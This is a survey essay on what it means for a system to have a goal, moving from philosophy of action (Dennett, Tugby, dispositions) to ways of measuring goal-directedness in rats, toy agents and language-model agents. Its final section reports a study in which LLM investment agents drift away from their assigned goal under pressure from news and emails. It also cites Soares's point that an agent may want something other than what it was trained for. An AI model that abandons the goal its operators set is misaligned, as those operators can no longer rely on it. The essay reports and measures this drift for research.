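A state inside a system that seems to represent a goal may likewise have no effect on what the system does. An agent may write "fix the login bug" in its notes and never read it again. Researchers who train probes to detect goals in a neural network's activity face the same problem, because the network may not use the information the probe finds.

A real example comes from *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003), in which rats with damage to the prelimbic area, part of the frontal cortex, were insensitive to the reward's value however much training they had. Nelson reports that damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area kept rats sensitive even after long training. When experimenters inactivated the infralimbic area in overtrained rats, the rats became sensitive to the reward's value again. Nelson takes this to mean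 that the rats had never lost their knowledge of what pressing produced, and that something had been suppressing it. Anyone who had found that knowledge in an overtrained rat's brain and concluded that it was guiding the pressing would have been wrong.

Internalists can reply that they always required the state to guide behaviour as well as represent the end. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the state and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. The reply answers the objection, but it means that examining a system's internal states alone cannot establish that it has a goal.

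Looking inside a system can also show whether it stores a goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a forum post about AI systems, calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if it divides into a goal and a process that pursues it. The post conjectures that systems which behave as if they had complicated goals in varied surroundings will usually be built this way, but it also points out that a maze-solving program could use either systematic search or rules of thumb. A program that always keeps a wall on its right gets out of many mazes, though it will circle a free-standing block forever. A program that searches every passage for a stored exit square gets out of those mazes and also the ones where the first program gets stuck. The first program has no stored destination, while the second can be sent somewhere else by changing its stored square.

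## Goals as part of the best description of a system

A person playing chess against a computer can rule out most of its legal moves by assuming that it wants to win and can tell which moves would help. This works whether or not the program stores a description of checkmate. On interpretive views, having a goal consists in being predictable in this way. A system has a goal to the extent that crediting it with one predicts its behaviour better than alternative descriptions do.

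### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics, as a cook does to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as designed. Most people can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they will be wrong if filling it with liquid helium has stopped it from working as designed. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

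The intentional stance works on much more than people. Dennett applies it to thermostats and to clams, which stay shut until they are "convinced" that danger has passed. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best, and this theory was good enough for protecting a water pump.

Attributing beliefs and desires seems to predict even the behaviour of furniture. Suppose the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it stays put, and it does. Dennett answers that nobody learns anything from this prediction, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and he chose the belief and desire to fit.

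The thermostat is harder to exclude. An engineer who understands the metal strip can predict everything the device does without mentioning a goal. Jonathan Bennett proposes a further condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Describing them all as attempts to get food shows what they have in common, which a list of mechanisms would not. By this standard, there is little reason to attribute a goal to the thermostat, because one mechanism covers all its behaviour. A system meets the condition more easily if it has many routes to its end.

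Dennett also thinks the thermostat barely qualifies. Its control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to other equipment, so little about the device ties its states to heat in particular. He imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose and buy fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, and so the number of ways to interpret its states.

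### Agents and devices

To judge whether a goal-based description of a system is better than the alternatives, we need to specify the alternatives and how to score them. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does this by describing every system in two ways. Described as a *device*, the system follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs, such as "if it's colder than the setting, start heating". Described as an *agent*, it has a goal, such as "keep the temperature near the setting", and usually takes the best action for reaching it.

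Which description is simpler depends on the system. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. The thermostat's two descriptions are about equally simple, so it is a borderline case. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. Its agent description, "it wants to win at Go," is much simpler than its mechanical description, which is an enormous list of numbers.

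To compare the descriptions, Orseau and colleagues calculate how probable each one makes the actions they observed. For devices, they average over many possible rules, and for agents, over many possible goals and rates of error. They give the two kinds of description equal probability at the start. If *A* is the probability of the observed actions given that the system is an agent, and *D* the probability given that it is a device, Bayes' rule says that

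probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible actions in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. An agent could have one of only four goals, each of which was to reach a particular balloon. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves. In the table, misfit is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description gives to the whole path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

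| Path of the triangle | Misfit as device | Misfit as agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
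| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the straight path, the misfits differ by 6.85. The path is therefore e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable under the agent description as under the device description, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 99.9%. The wandering path to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because the balloon was so hard to reach that getting there at all outweighed the detours.

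The last row shows a limit of the method. It gives a 92% probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, but this means only that the device description fit better than the other one. Both descriptions fit worse than assigning each of the four moves a probability of one quarter, which would have given a misfit of 138.6.

The verdicts also depend on which descriptions the observer allows. Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple rule predicts the wall-following triangle's path without any goal, though they admit it is tempting to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. But avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals they tested, so their calculation never compared that goal with the rule. Similarly, the triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because they allowed agents to switch goals. When they assumed a fixed goal, the misfit of the agent description rose from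 30.30 to 92.14, and the triangle counted as a device.

A general version of the test would consider every rule and goal that a computer program can express, and make shorter programs more probable at the start. The result would still depend on the observer's choices. If only length matters, the agent description can never beat the device description by more than a fixed amount, because a device's program can include instructions for working out what an agent would do. The observer can prevent this by also penalising slow programs. But this penalty doesn't count the agent description's planning time, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by penalising agent descriptions too, for example by counting the length of the goal twice. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

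Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's physical workings are consistent with reading its internal states as beliefs and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. This method doesn't need to compare predictions or list rival descriptions. It does need some limit on the goals and beliefs it allows, since the lectern's behaviour is perfectly consistent with the goals and beliefs imagined for it.

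### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the device with a simpler alternative, uniform guessing. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than treating all its options as equally likely. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes there 80% of the time.

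1. Pick a utility function. Here it gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. (A policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, by which a system's actions depend on what it observes.) A mouse could succeed 80% of the time by always finding cheese on the left and finding it 60% of the time on the right. But nothing in the goal of getting cheese explains a bias to the left, so the method uses the policy that succeeds 80% of the time on each side.
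3. From this family of policies, take the one that best predicts what the mouse does. For this mouse, it is the 80% policy.
4. Compare its predictions with uniform guessing. A prediction earns the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to what happened. The 80% policy earns 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72 on average, and guessing earns log₂ 0.5 = −1. The score is the difference, 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

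A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−1) = 1 bit, and a mouse that ignores it and moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so 0.28 bits becomes 0.19 and 1 bit becomes 0.69.

The policies in step 2 have a simple form. In a single choice, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(β*u*), where *u* is the action's expected utility and β says how strongly utility affects the choice. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random. At β = ln 2, the two actions have weights of 2 and ½, which is a ratio of 4 to 1 and gives the 80% policy. As β grows, the mouse gets closer to choosing perfectly. Step 3 therefore amounts to finding the best value of β. For a series of choices the score is

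max over β of the average of Σ [log₂ π_β(action) − log₂ (1/*n*)],

where π_β(action) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken, *n* is the number of options, and the sum covers all the choices in a run. Doubling every utility makes no difference, because halving β cancels it out.

The mouse with the bias to the left also scores 0.28 bits, because the score counts only the part of the pattern that can be predicted from the goal. Someone who knew about the bias could beat uniform guessing by 0.51 bits.

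MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. This evidence accumulates with each choice, so a mouse that makes ten choices at 80% accuracy scores 2.8 bits, while a mouse that makes one perfect choice scores 1 bit. The bacteria that Lee and McShea filmed had a slight preference for moving toward the attractant. If each move counts as a separate choice between two directions, this preference adds only 0.0006 bits a move, but the total over all 25,808 moves is about 16 bits, as much as sixteen perfect choices by the mouse. To compare the strength of two systems' tendencies, an investigator would have to divide each score by the number of choices.

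### Avoidance and unknown goals

A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, and one that always avoids it scores a full bit. This is because β can be negative, so the family includes policies that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that this makes sense if the score measures how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, and that the score could easily be made negative whenever the system does worse than random. That version is better for deciding what a system is pursuing, because a mouse that reliably avoids cheese is not pursuing it.

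If nobody knows what goal the system might have, the method tries a class of utility functions and keeps the highest score. In the mouse's case there are only three, which rank cheese above no cheese, below it, or equal to it. In larger problems a neural network can represent the utility function, and the computer adjusts the network and β together. This search may miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the score.

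The investigator must choose which variables the utility functions can be about. If they can be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because some function always prefers exactly what the system did. Flint raised the same worry about utility functions in general. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, and they warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces wouldn't reveal much. Leaving out a variable can also make the score too low. A language-model agent may add a feature for one user and remove it for another. A utility function about the software alone would fit this agent badly, so the variables should include the user's instruction.

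MacDermott and colleagues tested the method in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while a wind blows it one square upward 30% of the time. It gets +10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. In the first experiment, they made the agent choose the wrong action more and more often. Its measured goal-directedness fell toward zero, both for the true utility function and for the best one the search could find.

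In the second experiment the agent always acted optimally, but the goal grew from one square to four. Its score for the true utility function fell as the task got easier, because more policies would have done well, which made success weaker evidence of aiming at the goal. But when the computer searched for the utility function, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one. The highest score can therefore belong to a narrower goal than the one the agent was optimising.

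To compute their score, MacDermott and colleagues must run other policies in a system's environment as well as observe the system, and the calculation may be impractical in complicated settings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions under which behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle. The agent must see everything relevant, choose optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter must be able to design those environments. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

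### Agency relative to a frame

The score also depends on which options an observer says the system has. Suppose an observer says a dropped rock could fall, hover or rise. Under a utility function that prefers lower positions, the rock scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because it always falls. This is higher than the score of the mouse that never misses the cheese. If the observer says the rock can only fall, it scores 0.

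In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that it requires four properties. An observer has to decide separately about each property, and these decisions together form a *reference frame*.

The first property is individuality, or having a boundary that separates the system from its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The boundary of a learning program might include a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the program's best policy can change with the boundary.

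A system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't. One way to make the idea precise is to look for systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects, as Zachary Kenton and colleagues do in *Discovering Agents*. A rock may happen to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Abel and colleagues point out that this method starts from a causal model, and that whether a system appears to be an agent can depend on the choice of variables.

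The third property, normativity, means having a goal that regulates what the system does. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because it ranks all actions equally. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of usefulness, to say that a system *meaningfully* pursues a goal.

Adaptivity is the fourth. A thermostat changes its output when the room gets cold but follows the same rule all year, so whether it is adaptive depends on whether a change in output is enough or the rule itself must change.

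These examples show that an observer has to settle several things before asking whether a system is an agent. Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, but they have much less support for that claim. The two answers about the thermostat don't conflict, because they answer different questions, and each is correct whoever is asking. Abel and colleagues say it might be better to view the wall as lacking a source of action, so they seem to think some frames are better than others. The utility function of zero fits any behavior, so it can't be used to predict what a system will do, and it always scores 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Using prediction as the standard is itself a choice, as Abel and colleagues would say, but it isn't arbitrary for someone who wants to know what a system will do next.

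Speed also depends on a reference frame. A passenger walking through a train moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and perhaps 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are objective, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither an exact definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof of their claim. Without these, it's unclear whether agency is relative in the same way as speed, or whether observers with different frames have no way to compare their answers.

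### The case against objective measurement

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue for the stronger conclusion that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. Several of their arguments are about the mouse.

In one case, Rajcic and Søgaard remove the cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so searching looks the same as wandering, and all behaviour scores 0. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because everything is equally directed toward the missing cheese. "Too strict" would be more accurate, since a hungry mouse searching an empty grid has a goal but scores 0. But MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that a lack of evidence isn't a lack of goal-directedness, and an experimenter can get the evidence by putting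 the cheese back.

Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the observer models its choices. The mouse counts as goal-directed if the observer gives the two routes different utilities, but toward a different goal. If only ending up in the black hole matters, both routes have the same utility and the score is 0.

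In the next case, two mice decide simultaneously, and each can see what the other decides. Each decision therefore depends on the other, which creates a loop that the causal diagrams behind the measure don't allow. Game theory offers ways around this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, because each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning. This is a serious practical objection, since AI agents increasingly work with people and with one another. It doesn't show that there is nothing to measure, though, as Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say. The loop also comes partly from how they set up the case. Two mice that really moved at the same moment could see only each other's earlier moves, and a diagram of those has no loops.

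They think looking inside the system doesn't help. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They say this is because many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. But the result shows only that this program couldn't find the difference in the weights. Giving each network examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned.

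Their argument from Dennett's own theory is harder to answer. If crediting a system with a goal is justified by its usefulness for prediction, and two different goals are equally useful, then both are justified. A measure built on this theory therefore can't identify one of them as the goal the system really has. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather place AI agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without trying to define the agents' goals. This is a sensible way to test for dangerous behaviour, but it only partly avoids the problem, because persistence is always toward some end state and the observer still has to specify which one.

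### Patterns that are there to be missed

Dennett had already rejected the idea that goals and beliefs depend entirely on the observer. He wrote in 1981 that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about whether it works are "perfectly objective". He defends this with an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians know physics so well that they can predict everything people do, particle by particle. They don't need the intentional stance for people any more than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. If a goal existed only where an observer had no better way to predict, people would have no goals from the Martians' point of view.

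Dennett replies that the Martians would miss what different ways of doing the same thing have in common. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of the broker's fingers, but they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human who overhears one side of a telephone call. Mrs Gardner's husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision along the way, and can't understand how the human managed it with so little information.

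In this example, a "better" description has to mean one that needs less information, rather than one that is more accurate. The intentional stance correctly predicts nearly as much as the Martians' physics from far less information, whether or not anyone needs to use less.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a test for when such a pattern is real. A picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, a much shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. A pattern exists in data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with different eyes might never notice the bars, but the shorter description would still exist.

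The mouse's score can be read in the same way. A record of 1,000 trips to the left or right takes 1,000 bits to send in full. If the recipient knows where the cheese was each time, a code based on the mouse's 80% preference for it needs about 722 bits, plus a few more to state the goal. The saving of about 278 bits is the mouse's score of 0.28 bits multiplied by 1,000, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone attributes goals to mice.

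Dennett takes an example from the Game of Life, a grid on which cells switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a pattern on it that works as a computer and plays chess, although it would need around ten trillion cells. Because the rule is completely known, anyone patient enough could use it to predict every cell. But an observer who realised that the pattern was playing chess could usually predict its next move just by looking for a good one.

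This reply allows more than one description of a system's goal. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in the same series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern with many exceptions, and Brown uses a complicated one with few. Both make money, so both patterns are real, and which is better depends on how much work each is willing to do and how costly mistakes are. Dennett also accepts that two interpretations of a person may sometimes predict equally well, and that nothing further would then decide between them. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that more than one description can be justified. But not every description is, because someone who bet that the mouse was avoiding cheese would lose money.

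Bedau also objects to making goals depend on observers. He considers a defender of Nagel's definition who says that a persistent and flexible system has a goal only if people take a suitable interest in it. On this view, no system would be goal-directed without human beings, so no dinosaur ever hunted anything. His points about undiscovered species and the marble also count against this view.

These objections refute a view that requires actual interest, but they don't affect Dennett's. Anyone who assumed that a dinosaur wanted its prey could have predicted its movements more easily, even though nobody was there to do so. Abel and colleagues can say something similar, since a frame is a set of assumptions and doesn't need a person to hold it. Bedau's marble example still causes some trouble for the realist, because "it returns to the bottom of the bowl" is also shorter than a full list of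 the marble's positions. The marble's pattern is as real as the mouse's, so an interpretivist can deny that it is a goal only by comparing this description with another one, in this case the laws of motion, which are also short and are more exact.

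## Whether failure and changed circumstances count against a goal

If a mouse goes to the cheese on 80% of its trips, nobody concludes that it stopped wanting cheese on the other 20%. A system that misses every time is harder to judge. The torpedo that overcorrects never hits the ship but still seems to be aiming at it, whereas a torpedo with a jammed rudder doesn't seem to be aiming at anything. If neither ever hits, something other than success rate has to distinguish them.

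Tugby calls this the problem of failure and credits it to philosophers including Israel Scheffler, Lowell Nissen and Douglas Ehring. Nissen described definitions like Braithwaite's as "trial and success" theories, because under them an observer can attribute a goal only to a kind of system that has already reached it, by various routes and despite disturbances. Scheffler considered dropping the success requirement, but too many goals would then fit the same behaviour. A cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges could just as well be waiting for a bird.

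### What would have happened otherwise

The obvious repair is to ask what the system would have done in other circumstances. Woodfield, who didn't hold this kind of theory himself, suggested a version on Braithwaite's behalf, in which behaviour has a goal if it would have reached that goal if there had been no obstacles and nothing essential had been missing. The fish in the net meets this condition.

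The torpedo can meet this condition too. Suppose a thicker liquid halved the effect of each turn of the rudder. Each correction would then be 1.1 times the error instead of 2.2 times, so an error of 10 degrees would become −1, then 0.1, and the torpedo would home in on the ship. The jammed torpedo would also hit a ship that happened to lie straight ahead, but it wouldn't follow if the ship turned. The condition therefore has to include persistence as well as the hit, as Tugby's version does.

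Tugby objects that philosophers have already tried to define dispositions, such as fragility, in this way, and that the same counterexamples arise in both debates. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Philosophers call such a device a *fink*, because it removes a disposition just when the disposition would have shown itself. Nissen had described a similar case about goals in 1981, in which someone sincerely sets out to unlock a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock.

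The philosopher David Lewis answered Martin by adding the condition that the object must keep, for long enough, the internal property that the disposition depends on. If the wire had stayed as it was, current would have flowed, and if the person at the door had kept their nerve, they would have opened it. Lewis's condition helps less with the torpedo, because its fault is internal. With its insides fixed, the fault remains, and only a change outside it, like the thicker liquid, can make it succeed.

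Other counterexamples leave the object's internal makeup unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a glass wrapped in packing material, which stays fragile but wouldn't break if struck. The packing is a *mask*. Tugby's example for goals is a bird of prey that keeps missing because its targets cast unusual shadows that disorient it. There are also *mimics*. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if the noise annoyed a bystander so much that he tore it apart. Ehring's example for goals is a bird that systematically wounds its prey without killing it. Its goal is to kill, but it behaves just like a bird whose goal is to wound, in both actual and imagined cases.

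A defender will want to exclude all such interference, as Woodfield meant to do with the word "obstacles". But no one could list every possible obstacle, and defining an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome makes the condition empty. The condition would then be only that the bird would kill its prey unless something stopped it, and a rock meets that condition too.

Some philosophers defend the simple account of fragility by denying that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi holds that it is disposed only to break when struck *without the packing*. But it is hard to believe that the bird, by the same reasoning, would lose the goal of killing its prey whenever the sun cast the shadows and regain it when the sky clouded over.

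Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no definition of this kind could work. His argument also still allows counterfactuals to be used as evidence. An investigator who suspects that the shadows matter can test this by watching the bird on a cloudy day, without first listing everything else that might go wrong.

### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby suggests that goal-directedness is a real disposition, or *power*, of the system, and that this power explains what the system would do in other circumstances, rather than the reverse. On this view, the torpedo would follow the ship through a thicker liquid because it is directed at the ship. A system can also fail to reach its goal and still be directed at it, since many powers are never exercised, just as a glass that nobody ever strikes is still fragile. To count as goal-directedness, a power must also have Nagel's persistence and plasticity.

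Philosophers disagree about what makes a power a power *for* one particular thing. George Molnar and others compare a power's link to that thing to a thought, which can be about something that doesn't exist. Alexander Bird treats the link as a relation between properties, and Kroll treats it as a basic state of being directed at an end. On any of these accounts, the torpedo can have a definite target that it never hits.

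None of them identifies the target, however. The torpedo swings wider from almost any starting error, and again after a disturbance, so it seems to have a power to swing wider as well as a power to reach the ship. Something else has to explain why only one of these is its goal. Tugby also leaves open how flexible and persistent a power must be. If the threshold is low, nearly every power will qualify, which the philosopher Nancy Cartwright seems happy to accept. Tugby also finds it unclear whether a power can be directed at something impossible, so the inventor of the perpetual motion machine remains unexplained.

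### Which cases count, and for how much

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) proposes that an object has a disposition if it would show it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, where each case specifies everything that could affect the result. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on one decisive counterfactual. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011) discusses their example of a concrete block that survives heavy blows but shatters if it lands on one corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. One such case doesn't make the block fragile. Similarly, the bird can still have its goal despite the shadows, because it would kill its prey in plenty of other conditions.

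The proposal also allows for degrees, whereas a single counterfactual is either true or false. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of cases. Applied to goals, the proposal gives a success rate calculated over possible as well as actual trials.

Vetter complains that "suitable" is left unexplained. A typical fragile object might break 70% of the time when someone drops it. Someone disposed to become violent in the evening might do so on only a third of evenings. And if the cases include every situation a glass could be in, such as standing in a cupboard, even a fragile one may break in less than 1% of them. Because the proportion can be almost anything, it doesn't set a standard. Goals have the same problem, since the falcon fails in most of its dives and spends much of its life not hunting.

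Comparing two systems doesn't require a threshold, but it does require weights. Suppose system A succeeds in 90% of ordinary cases and 10% of altered ones, while system B succeeds in 60% of both. If ordinary cases get a share *w* of the weight, A's overall rate is

0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.1 + 0.8*w*.

A's score exceeds B's 60% only when *w*, the weight given to ordinary cases, is greater than 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If 95% of the cases the systems meet are ordinary and every case counts equally, A scores 86%, well above B. If ordinary and altered cases each get half the weight, A scores 50% and B is ahead.

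Giving every *kind* of case the same weight doesn't settle the matter either. With two kinds, ordinary and altered, B wins. But if someone divided the ordinary cases into mornings, afternoons and evenings, three of the four kinds would be ordinary, and A would win by 70% to 60%, although neither system had changed. There are also infinitely many possible cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how hard it is to find a non-arbitrary way of comparing infinite sets.

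The right weights depend on what the comparison is for. A buyer who wants to know how often a system will work should weight the cases by how often they will come up. Someone who wants to know whether the system is pursuing the end should give the altered cases more weight, because a fixed routine could produce A's 90% in the ordinary cases. But A's poor results in the altered cases might also be due to their greater difficulty, and a system can pursue an end it isn't good at reaching.

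### Ability and effort

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, says that an AI system wants an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it brings the outcome about from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. People don't usually say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to if it got rid of the oranges someone had put in it, went to the pantry for apples and then found a power socket.

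Soares concludes that wanting things is more or less the same as being able to complete long projects. Long projects keep running into new obstacles, and only a system that keeps redirecting itself toward its target is likely to finish. An agent that completes long software tasks would therefore want something, though Soares adds that what it wants needn't be what its developers trained it to do.

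This is plausible as a sufficient condition for wanting, but it doesn't work as a necessary one. If it were necessary, a beginner who loses every game of chess wouldn't want to win, and the overshooting torpedo wouldn't want anything.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has toward a given goal, and score it as

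(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. A model that can measure well enough to average 17 cm but actually averages 16 scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that could average at most 16 cm would score 1 for the same towers, because they are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

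The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves the error. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by giving it the separate task of estimating the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that looked tallest.

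Another task was to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A final version combined building and measuring. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 random set-ups for each task.

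Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then continued without taking more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build.

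A long conversation can make a language model perform worse, which might have explained these results. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the smaller tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length wasn't the main cause.

On the two-block task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. The difference was clearest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measuring ability allowed.

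The score depends on the assumption that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model takes too few readings even when measuring is all it has to do, its ability will look lower than it is and its score will be too high. A low score need not mean weak goal-directedness. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, it may be trading accuracy for brevity. The score is also undefined for a system whose best possible performance is no better than chance, because the formula then divides by zero.

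*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* controls for ability by changing the circumstances without making the task harder. Its agent, based on the model GPT-OSS-20B, sees a whole maze and moves through it one square at a time. Its moves were less accurate in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but that may only be because those mazes are harder. The experimenters then reflected and rotated the mazes, or swapped the start with the goal, which kept the shortest path the same length. They found no significant difference in performance.

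Some mazes also contained a useless key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but that success rate doesn't show that it picked up the key in 17% of them, or that three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key.

These results suggest that it is better to give failure less weight when the altered case is harder than the original. Failure in a rotated maze would count heavily against the claim that the agent is trying to reach the goal, because the agent has just solved an equally difficult maze, but failure in a much bigger maze would count for little.

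### Drifting away from a goal

An agent can also pursue a goal at first and then abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this *goal drift* in a simulated investment firm. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no order to switch. The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

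All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Agents meant to maximise profits ended with scores of 0.51 to 0.93, and agents meant to minimise emissions ended with scores of 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell significantly when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other consideration.

Arike and colleagues then made the task less repetitive. The agent had to pursue profits as a means to its real goal of reducing emissions, and then go back to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the right purchases after the switch in all 240 runs, even when the first phase had lasted 64 steps, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

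An agent under steady pressure can keep acting in line with its goal just by repeating its earlier purchases, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever. After the switch, repetition leads it away from that goal. To test this explanation, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long block of meaningless text, and most models drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying patterns from the record, but most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

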